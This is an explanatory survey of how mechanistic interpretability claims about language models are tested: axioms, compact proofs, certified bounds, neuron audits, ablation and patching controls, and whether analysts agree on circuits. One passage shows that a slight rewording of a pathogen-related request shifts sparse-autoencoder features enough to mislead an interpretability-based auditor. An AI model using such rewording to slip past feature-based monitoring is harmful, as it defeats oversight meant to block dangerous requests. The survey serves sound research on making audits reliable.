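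Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small two-layer language model that solves a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. Each puzzle had up to five true-or-false variables and ten clauses such as "x is true or y is false". The model had to determine whether some assignment of the variables satisfies all ten clauses, and was right 99.76% of the time. According to their explanation, the first layer collects the two halves of each clause. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 MLP neurons respond to particular assignments that satisfy the puzzle. The model outputs "satisfiable" if any of the 34 is active enough.

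They compared two accounts of what makes those neurons active. In the simple account, each neuron has a list of assignments and becomes active if any of them satisfies the puzzle. The detailed account also lets some assignments make a neuron less active. The error rates, given here as upper 95% confidence bounds, pointed in opposite directions:

| Account of the 34 neurons | Puzzles with at least one neuron wrong | Puzzles where using the account changes the answer |
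|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Detailed | 18.2% | 1.28% |

An auditor who checked only answers would choose the simple account, even though it is the worse description of the neurons. That choice would be reasonable for predicting the model's answers to similar puzzles, but riskier for predicting how the model would respond to a change in those neurons.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested other researchers' 2023 explanation of a model that adds two numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. The model turns the numbers into sines and cosines and combines them with trigonometric identities. The explanation passed all four axioms with no observed errors, but the result depended on what counted as a match. For the middle step, Palumbo and colleagues treated two states as equal if they had the same effects later. When they instead compared the states' numerical values, rounded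 to one decimal place, the explanation failed on every input. Ignoring differences that never affect an answer makes sense for someone who relies only on the answers, but it makes the internal check less independent of the output check.

The axioms do not guarantee a unique explanation. Palumbo and colleagues consider them necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and the analyst still chooses the translations, which Sutter and colleagues found to be a problem. A stricter axiom would require that compiling the explanation back into a network reproduces the original weights, but Palumbo and colleagues state it only informally and leave it for future work.

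### Proofs of accuracy built from a mechanism

Other research avoids the problem of rival explanations by using the mechanism to prove something about the model's behaviour. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They wanted to prove that a given model's accuracy, averaged over all possible inputs, is at least some number b.

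There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run each model on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes far too long for larger models. Understanding the mechanism allows a shorter proof. Each model has one attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to. Because the head's output is a weighted average over the numbers in the sequence, Gross and colleagues could show that if a model gets certain simple sequences right, with at most three different numbers, it must also get the more varied ones right. The proof then only has to check the simple sequences.

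| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without knowing which parts barely vary | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The last two rows show how understanding a model can tighten a guarantee with the same amount of computation. Suppose a model's margin of safety is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and checking every combination of x, y and z takes too long. An analyst can quickly bound the margin by adding the lowest value of f to the lowest value of g. This is too pessimistic, because the two lowest values may require different values of y, while f and g must share the same y. If the analyst knows that g hardly depends on z, they can instead average g over z, add this average to f, and find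 the lowest value of the sum. Only the small difference between g and its average then needs a separate worst-case bound. In these models, this method doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

The proof assumes that any part of the model the analyst does not understand reduces accuracy as much as it could. A poor explanation therefore leads to a weak guarantee, but never to a false one. If two conflicting explanations both lead to valid proofs, the model's accuracy is at least the higher of the two bounds, whichever explanation is right. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations from any source by how strong a guarantee each one supports and how little computation the proof takes.

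The same worst-case assumptions make the method hard to scale. The models' attention depends on a product of several matrices, which is close to a very simple matrix. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. In a deep network, such errors could build up at every layer. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about the typical case instead of the worst case.

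A proof of this kind also needs an exact definition of the right answer and of the inputs it covers. Both are easy to specify when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. Nobody has a formal definition of a correct diagnosis or a justified refusal, so nobody can yet state the theorem to prove for most decisions that people care about.

### How far formal guarantees have reached

Later researchers wrote compact proofs for models that do modular addition and, more generally, combine elements of mathematical groups. These tasks are harder than finding a maximum, but the models are still small. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to writing such proofs for larger models is the difficulty of the writing itself, which people had done by hand. AI tools can now write formal proofs, so that obstacle may shrink, but the compounding errors will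 be harder to deal with.

Other groups have handled larger models by proving weaker results. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan search automatically for circuits that provably stay faithful over a continuous range of inputs, whereas most methods check only a sample. The paper's guarantees cover vision models.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound the errors of sparse autoencoders and of transcoders, which are similar networks that imitate an MLP. Rudin's objection applies to both because they only imitate part of a model. For one layer at a time, Ladner and Althoff prove that no activation in a given region differs from its imitation by more than some amount δ. The region covers the activations they recorded when they replaced words in a sentence with synonyms. In GPT-2, the bounds were larger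 in later layers, and so were the largest errors they could find by searching, which means that the imitations really are worse there.

They also show how this could mislead an auditor. In one example, the most active features for a request were about growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording, the top features were about workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. For a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only 8 or 9 of the 20 most active features in place in the worst layer. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of these small rewordings. Training the autoencoder with the proof in mind cut the bound δ by about 90%, but they could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features after a rewording.

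In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to certify that an attention head keeps attending most to the same word when every number in the input's internal representation shifts by up to ε. Wang and colleagues had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small as detecting a repeated name. With ε at 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify one head on all 60 test sentences and the second on only one. The second head was less consistent even without any shift, attending to the expected word in only 36 of the 60 sentences.

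This is a real difference between two heads with the same label, but it is little help in deciding whether to rely on the model. The certificates cover where a head attends, not what the model decides. The shifts they allow, 0.001 to 0.002, are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certified region contains no sentence other than the original. In later layers, the certificates also depend on an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor, which is weaker than a proof.

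The largest model that Zhang and colleagues certified in this way was GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters. They certified 41% of the attention patterns they tested in its second layer, taking about 45 minutes per example. Ladner and Althoff's bounds for single layers extend to Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

Nobody in this line of work has yet verified an explanation of a whole pretrained language model. Ladner and Althoff propose to do this one block at a time, proving that every possible output of one block falls within the region already verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified region is about five times too small.

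## Intervention experiments: does the named part do what is claimed?

Nobody can yet prove that an explanation of a whole language model is correct, so the evidence for most claims about mechanisms comes from ablation and patching. If ablating or patching a part changes the model's decisions, that part matters, but further experiments are needed to show that it does the specific job claimed.

### Goodfire's case for readable neurons

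Many researchers stopped studying single neurons because one neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, of the AI startup Goodfire, had long shared their pessimism, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) he argued that they gave up too soon. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. He also trained improved versions of that model, ranging 300-fold in size. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones.

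Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two half-neurons. About 90% of the half-neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the analyst includes.

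Some researchers are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works. Hilton's figure does not necessarily contradict Cammarata's, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they combine to produce a decision.

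In November, Goodfire published a technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and write a short description of each. They then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model acting as judge read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
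- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token. For strong activations, these predictions recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, out of the damage that could be restored at all.
- **Input synthesis.** Using the description, a model wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these tests to pass. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "American states" will still separate the passages that activate it from random text. Accuracy can also be misleading when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest. The judge will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995.

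Simulation is a more demanding test, but how good a score of 73% is depends on how much a perfect simulation could achieve. If removing a neuron raised the model's error by 10 units and a perfect simulation could undo only 6 of them, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 4.4. EleutherAI, a research group, points out a weakness in an older form of simulation, which scores how well predicted activations correlate with real ones. A simulator that marks the word "stop" wherever it occurs can score well even if the neuron responds to "stop" only in certain contexts.

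Input synthesis shows that the description names something that activates the neuron, but other things may activate it too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. To explain a decision, an auditor needs to know what a neuron adds to the output, which a description of its inputs can leave out.

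Their broader results support Goodfire, though. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) adds that neurons can help an auditor find behaviours researchers have planted in a model.

### How many neurons an explanation needs

Readable neurons are most useful when only a few matter at a time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by just 2.9%.

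inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise. Within each of the four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. In the model that Goodfire tested, one expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

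Explaining everything the model does with one token could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one is readable. Explaining one decision may involve far fewer, since most of them may not affect it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for tracing circuits made of neurons. For questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps and can be used to steer the answer.

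### The Lion King neurons

Goodfire's essay includes a test on a single decision. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the villain. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons it had found to be related to the film, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

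The comparison with random neurons shows that removing just any 18 neurons would not have changed the answer. Yavuz (2026) points out in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that the result does not establish whether all 18 were necessary, whether other neurons could have the same effect, or whether the group matters for other questions. In its public account, Goodfire also does not say how it chose the size of the group or what it replaced the removed activations with.

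Yavuz tried to answer these questions for similar groups of neurons in smaller models. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so the results do not refute Goodfire's finding, but they show which questions this kind of demonstration can leave open.

### A group that passes the usual checks

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B chose which of two cities, such as Paris and Stockholm, was the capital of a country. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons mainly by how much setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer. Setting all 12 to zero cut that preference by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Setting the selected neurons to zero also reduced the preference on rephrased questions, and cut it by 24% on ten new ones.

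When Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the preference did not change. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of only 0.12. Setting them to zero removed a constant signal that the rest of the model relied on, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal contained anything about Paris. An analyst who saw only the effect of zeroing could easily conclude that the neurons store or retrieve capitals. Wang and colleagues had avoided this error in their study of GPT-2 small by replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros.

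Someone who trusted the model's answers about capitals because of this group would be relying on a part whose activation is the same for every country. The group's effect carried over to new questions, but this gives no further reason for trust, because a constant signal will affect the answers to all of them.

### How few neurons are enough

The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz wrote 20 questions and, for each of three models, kept the 10 or 11 that the model could answer reliably. For each question, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the run on the full question.

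| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where patching 12 selected neurons made the model prefer the first-step answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| The same with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons that changed "Scar" to "Simba" | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Changed questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

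The full group was rarely necessary, and often two separate parts of it could each change the answer. Whether this happened seemed to depend on how strongly the model initially preferred the right answer. Separate subsets were each enough to change the answer in 13 of 15 questions where the preference was below 4 logits, compared with 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this is only suggestive, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. If two groups of neurons each contribute 3 logits, removing either one will overturn a preference of 2 but not a preference of 5, even though each group contributes the same amount in both cases. Whether a group appears to be solely responsible for a decision therefore depends partly on how close the decision was.

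The neurons carried some information about the particular question. Patching them typically raised the logit of the first-step answer by 4.1 and lowered that of the right answer by 3.7, so the patch did more than damage the right answer. The same neurons had much less effect on other questions. But copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question had about half the effect of the matching patch, so some of that effect was disruption. The models also typically gave the first-step answer when they failed a two-step question without any intervention. A change from "Scar" to "Simba" could therefore mean that the patch supplied "Simba", or that it blocked the second step and left the model with its usual mistake.

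These experiments are small, with models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and only one random group per question. Yavuz also changed activations only at the last token of the prompt and picked the 12 neurons largely for their individual effects, which could miss neurons that matter only in combination. The more important limit for a claim about the mechanism is that a smallest sufficient subset is smallest only among subsets of those 12 neurons, and neurons outside the group may have the same effect.

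### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

Many claims go beyond saying that a part matters and give it a role, such as telling the model to add. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, devised a stress test for such claims about attention heads. It asks four things of a head:

1. Necessity: removing the head harms one kind of question more than others.
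2. Decodability: a classifier can read what the prompt asks for from the head's activations.
3. Reversibility: putting the head's original activation back repairs the damage.
4. Transfer: copying the activation into a different prompt makes the model perform the computation from the original one.

Quirke studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) on five types of question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke ran the full transfer test on about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

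The results can conflict, as they do for Qwen's clock-time questions. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cut its probability to about 15% of its original value. For other kinds of question, the same removal lowered the log-probability by at most 0.486, leaving at least about 62% of the original probability. Classifiers identified the kind of question in the prompt from Qwen's selected heads with 77% to 91% accuracy. Restoring the leading head's original activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the head helps the model understand the question.

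Suppose one prompt asks for the time three hours after 5:00 and another asks for the time three hours before it. If the head's activation makes the model add, copying it from the first prompt into the second should shift the model's answer from 2:00 towards 8:00. In Qwen, copying the activation from addition prompts into subtraction prompts raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying it from other subtraction prompts raised it more, by 1.338. The activation affected the output in some broad way without specifying addition.

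Quirke's matched test therefore needs several controls. One copies the activation from a prompt that asks for the same computation in different words, and another from a prompt that has the same answer but asks for a different computation. A third copies the prompt's own activation back, which should change nothing. Quirke counts a transfer as successful only if the patch has a larger effect than these controls and changes which answer the model ranks first. Eight of the representative heads and groups of heads that Quirke lists had passed the first three tests, and all eight failed the fourth.

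A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the test may not be sensitive enough. Quirke checked this in Qwen with a function vector, an internal pattern that earlier research had shown could carry a task from one prompt to another. Adding the vector raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task unclear, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The transfer tests on heads also had to override an explicit instruction, so this check does not show that those tests could have detected a portable instruction.

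Quirke then trained a tiny model three times to add and subtract. In one run, the model developed a compact internal state that could override the instruction. The test found this state, with a success rate of 94% compared with 33% for the best random control. This shows that the method can work on an instruction stored in the running total, but not that it works on attention heads in a large model.

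Despite these failures, there is still good evidence that clock-time answers depend on this head. There isn't good evidence that the head signals addition, so an auditor should not use it to monitor or control which operation the model performs. A mechanism claim has to pass the transfer test only if it gives a part a role across different prompts, because a head can be useful in its own prompt without storing anything that works elsewhere.

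### A patch can open a route the model does not use

A patch can mislead even when it changes the answer as predicted. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that patching a direction in a model's activations (a particular combination of numbers) can change the output through a route that the model has but does not use for the behaviour in question. Quirke calls this a dormant route.

A simple example is a network with two internal numbers, A and B. A is 1 when the input has some property and −1 when it does not, but the later layers ignore A. B is 0 for every input, although the later layers would respond if it changed. The network handles the property elsewhere.

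Suppose a researcher suspects that the sum A + B represents the property. A probe would confirm it, since the sum is 1 with the property and −1 without. The researcher then patches the sum from an input with the property into an input without it. To raise the sum from −1 to 1 along this direction, the patch adds 1 to both numbers:

(A, B) = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

B is now 1, so the later layers change the output. The sum has passed both a probe and a patching test, even though the network never uses it. It passed the probe because A correlates with the property, and it passed the patching test because B affects the output, but only the patch connected A and B.

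Copying A and B separately exposes the problem. A changes from −1 to 1, which has no effect on the later layers, and B stays at 0, so the output does not change. Researchers are most likely to encounter this illusion when they search for the direction that best changes the output, as they do when they train a translation to maximise interchange intervention accuracy. Such a search can find a dormant route as easily as the one the model uses.

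A dormant route is misleading to someone deciding whether to trust the model, because it does not explain the model's past decisions and blocking it would not prevent the same decisions in future.

### Parts that take over after an ablation

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, backup heads made up for most of the lost effect. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a similar pattern, the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for an ablated layer.

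Suppose an attention head adds 3 logits to the right answer. When a researcher removes it, other heads increase their contribution by 2.5, so the model's preference for that answer falls by only 0.5. The researcher might conclude that the head contributed a sixth of what it actually did. To find how much the other heads made up, the researcher can measure the head's direct contribution before removing it and compare that with the fall afterwards. Removing the backup heads as well gives a further check, provided that the researcher can find them all.

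Facts may be especially hard to trace to a few parts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, because the model recalls the fact through several paths. The neurons on those paths generally represented related concepts, so a person could still interpret them. But this redundancy makes it hard to be sure that disabling one part has removed an unwanted behaviour.

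### What sparse autoencoders add to simpler methods

A sparse autoencoder puts another trained network between the researcher and the model, so its results need their own baselines. One baseline is the model's raw neurons, which require no extra training. Arora and colleagues found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained tools more generally and found that steering a model with neurons worked about as well. Neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but better than keyword search.

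Simple methods also do well on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated rap lyrics about the field on Stanford's website, cites the result that sparse autoencoders did worse there than even simple baselines. This means that a readable feature is not evidence that the autoencoder has found the units the model computes with, though such features may still be useful for suggesting hypotheses.

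The choice of baseline can also flatter an autoencoder. Researchers often report the share of loss recovered. They replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, measure the model's loss, and compare it with the loss when they set the activations to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

Suppose the original loss is 2, the reconstruction raises it to 2.5, and replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 12. The autoencoder recovers 9.5/10, or 95%, of the difference. If replacing the activations with their average raised the loss only to 4, the autoencoder would recover 1.5/2, or 75%. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that an increase of half a unit at this level is a serious loss of ability. In reply, Leo Gao agreed that comparing with zeros gives misleadingly large numbers.

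A random baseline is a stricter test of the method. The researcher runs the same analysis on random directions in the activations, or trains the autoencoder on a copy of the model with random weights, and has the same judge score the results. If these features score nearly as high for readability as the original ones, the scores reflect the autoencoder, the texts or the judge more than anything the model has learned. This check matters because the non-linear translations in Sutter and colleagues' experiments scored almost perfectly on models that had never been trained.

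### Matching controls to errors

No single control covers all of these errors, so an experiment that passes one can still fail another. The analyst's choice of metric and method of removing parts can also change the result.

| Possible error | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any damage of the same size would change the answer | Remove or patch random parts from the same layers | With 18 random neurons removed, "Scar" kept a probability of 0.91 |
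| The part supplies a constant signal, not information about the case | Swap in its activations from other inputs of the same kind | In Yavuz's capitals study, the effect fell from 27% to about zero |
| The patch damages the right answer without supplying another | Look at each answer's logit separately | Yavuz's patches raised the first-step answer by 4.1 logits |
| The group is larger than necessary, or one of several that would do | Test its subsets and report the original preference | Four of 12 neurons were enough to produce "Simba" in Qwen3-1.7B |
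| The patch moves general context, not the claimed computation | Patch from prompts with the same computation, and from prompts with the same answer | In Quirke's clock-time test, the control had the larger effect, 1.338 against 1.209 |
| A failed transfer reflects an insensitive test | Try a state already known to transfer, under the same conditions | A function vector worked in unclear prompts but not against an explicit instruction |
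| The patch opens a dormant route | Patch the whole activation, and each component of the direction separately | Copying A and B separately left the output unchanged |
| Backup parts hide the effect of an ablation | Measure the direct contribution first, then remove the backups too | Removing the name movers cut GPT-2 small's preference by only 5% |
| The description of a part is too broad | Test it on near misses as well as random text | "American states" for a neuron that responds only to Colorado |
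| The method finds structure in any network | Repeat it on random directions and an untrained copy | Non-linear translations scored almost perfectly on untrained models |

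## Would a second analyst find the same mechanism?

Controls like these test one analyst's finding. A second competent analyst studying the same model might still report a different mechanism. Researchers have disagreed in this way about networks far simpler than a language model.

Lan and colleagues describe a dispute over small networks that learned group operations. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such a network represents the elements as matrices and multiplies them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues concluded that it sorts the elements into cosets, equal-sized blocks built from a smaller group inside the larger one. Both papers passed peer review. Wilson Wu and colleagues then showed that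 each account was partly right, but that the two had been impossible to compare because their methods differed. Someone who read only one of the first two papers could not have known this.

Analysts could use compact proofs to rank rival explanations of networks this small. For a language model, a more practical check is to repeat the analysis with different reasonable choices and count how often the conclusion changes.

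### Counting how often the conclusion changes

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this for the name task in GPT-2 small. The aim was to find out whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires, which is of little use if a second analyst would file something incompatible. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from published work:

- the method of searching for important connections (seven options);
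- what replaces the activations of the parts left out (seven);
- how to corrupt the sentence (four, for the replacement methods that need a corrupted sentence);
- the metric for judging a circuit (four);
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size (three);
- the wording of the prompts (two);
- the random seed, which picks the prompts (five).

Mahale registered the plan before the main run, so the results could not influence it. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of its main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

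The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses, picked at random, lead to different statements. If N analyses produce several statements, and n of them produce a given one, then

flip rate = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all the statements) / (N(N − 1)).

Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five report one mechanism, three a second and two a third. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analysts, 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree. The flip rate, the share of pairs that disagree, is 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69.

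The modal share is the proportion of analyses that give the most common statement, here 5/10 = 0.5. Mahale calls a statement filable at tolerance α if the modal share is at least 1 − α. At a tolerance of 0.2, at least 80% of the analyses would have to agree, so the most common statement here is not filable.

GPT-2 small also failed, with a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common statement, with a 41.1% share, was that the circuit is distributed and mainly in the early layers. The second most common, with 28.5%, was that the circuit is sparse and mainly in the late layers. A simpler version of the program, which could produce only two statements, still had a flip rate of 39.5%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if both statements were equally common.

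Filability measures only whether analysts agree, and analysts who share a bad method can all be wrong. It also depends on which analyses are counted. If someone added 15 near-copies of the analyses by the five who agreed, the modal share would rise to 20/25, or 0.8, and the statement would pass without any new evidence. Mahale requires a citation for each option, which limits this but does not prevent it. A developer who wants to file a statement should therefore not choose which analyses are counted.

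### How much of the disagreement is about size

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 connections to 10,000 of the model's 32,491.

| Analyses compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All 7,561 | 73.2% |
| Only those with the same metric | 59.4% |
| All, with size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Only circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| Only circuits of the same size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

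Of the seven choices, the metric mattered most. Fixing the random seed lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Size results from the seven choices, and holding it constant removed more disagreement than fixing any one of them.

The two most common statements may describe parts of the same mechanism, although Mahale regards them as contradictory. An analyst who keeps only ten connections may see mostly the name movers, which do the last step, while one who keeps thousands also sees the heads that do the earlier steps. Someone who read only one of the statements would not know that it might describe only part of the mechanism.

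The remaining 27% is an average across circuit sizes with very different flip rates. Every circuit with 5,000 or more connections gave the same statement, while the flip rate at each smaller size was between 34% and 58%. The agreement among large circuits isn't reassuring, because randomly chosen connections also give a single statement at that size. A random set of 1,000 or more connections involves every head and MLP in the model.

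This also complicates the comparison with chance. When Mahale pooled all sizes, random circuits had a lower flip rate than discovered ones, 67.7% against 73.2%, because the large random circuits could not disagree. Comparing only circuits of the same size reversed the result, with 42.3% for random circuits and 27.5% for discovered ones. So circuit discovery does find something real about the model, but most of this advantage comes from circuits with 10 connections. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, random circuits still gave more consistent statements.

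About a third of the 7,561 circuits had just 10 connections, and circuits of that size gave the right answer only about half the time, as often as guessing between the two names would. A careful analyst would be unlikely to file a statement based on such a circuit, so the overall flip rate probably overstates how much careful analysts would disagree. But the flip rate was also high among larger circuits, at 57% for those with 2,000 connections.

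All of this concerns one small model and one task. As of August 2026, Mahale had registered a smaller repeat on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from another family, but had not yet run it.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Researchers usually measure how alike two circuits are by their overlap, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 40 have an overlap of 40/160, or 0.25. In Mahale's study, the median pair had an overlap of 0.04. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.041 between two circuits that both solve the name task perfectly.

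Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether such differences matter. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each model saw a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and had to supply the next word. From each model, they extracted separate circuits for rare words, common words, two groups in between, and a mixture. They did this three times, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

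In the largest model, circuits for different word groups overlapped by only 0.37 on average, and even repeated extractions for the same group reached only 0.39. Yet a circuit did about as well on the words used for another extraction as on the words used for its own. Connections that appeared for only one word group were not specialised for that group. When Makou and colleagues added them to the connections common to all the groups, accuracy on other groups rose 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the group they came from. In every model but the smallest, the connections found for at least three of the five conditions recovered practically all of the full circuits' accuracy.

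The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer groups were 92% accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common groups were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. The gap would still matter to an auditor who tested a circuit on common words and relied on it for rare ones.

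They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small models to either copy the answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. A second task, matching verbs to subjects in the five Pythia models, gave much the same result as copying.

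### A test that could decide between them

Both results could be right, because the two studies varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the same search method, and used a threshold that produced circuits with most of the model's accuracy. Mahale changed the search method and kept circuits that often failed at the task.

They still disagree about what different circuits mean. Mahale argues that the circuits in the name task are not interchangeable, because they succeed on different sentences. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of sentences about whether the answer came out right, but this was hardly more than chance. The measure for this is Cohen's kappa:

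kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two circuits are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of sentences, and kappa is 0. If they always fail on the same sentences, kappa is 1. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015.

However, a low kappa does not show that the mechanisms differ, because a circuit's errors may come from what the analyst cut away, and two analysts can cut away different things around the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues also found values near zero between repeated extractions for the same words, although those circuits did equally well on each other's test data. Circuits can also be equally accurate without sharing a mechanism, as the two ways of computing XOR show.

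A better test would start with pairs of Mahale's circuits that are the same size, reproduce the model's answers well and lead to conflicting statements. An analyst would run each circuit under the conditions that produced the other, and then run only the connections they share. If the shared connections alone reproduced the answers nearly as well as the full circuits, the conflict would come from how analysts trim and summarise the same mechanism.

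If two analysts found different circuits, they could test both by removing from the full model the connections unique to one circuit, then those unique to the other, and then both sets together. If removing either set alone lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points but removing both lowered it by 60, the model would have two routes that can substitute for each other, and each analyst would have found one. Makou and colleagues say that only ablating several circuits in this way could show that a model has independent routes, and they have not done it.

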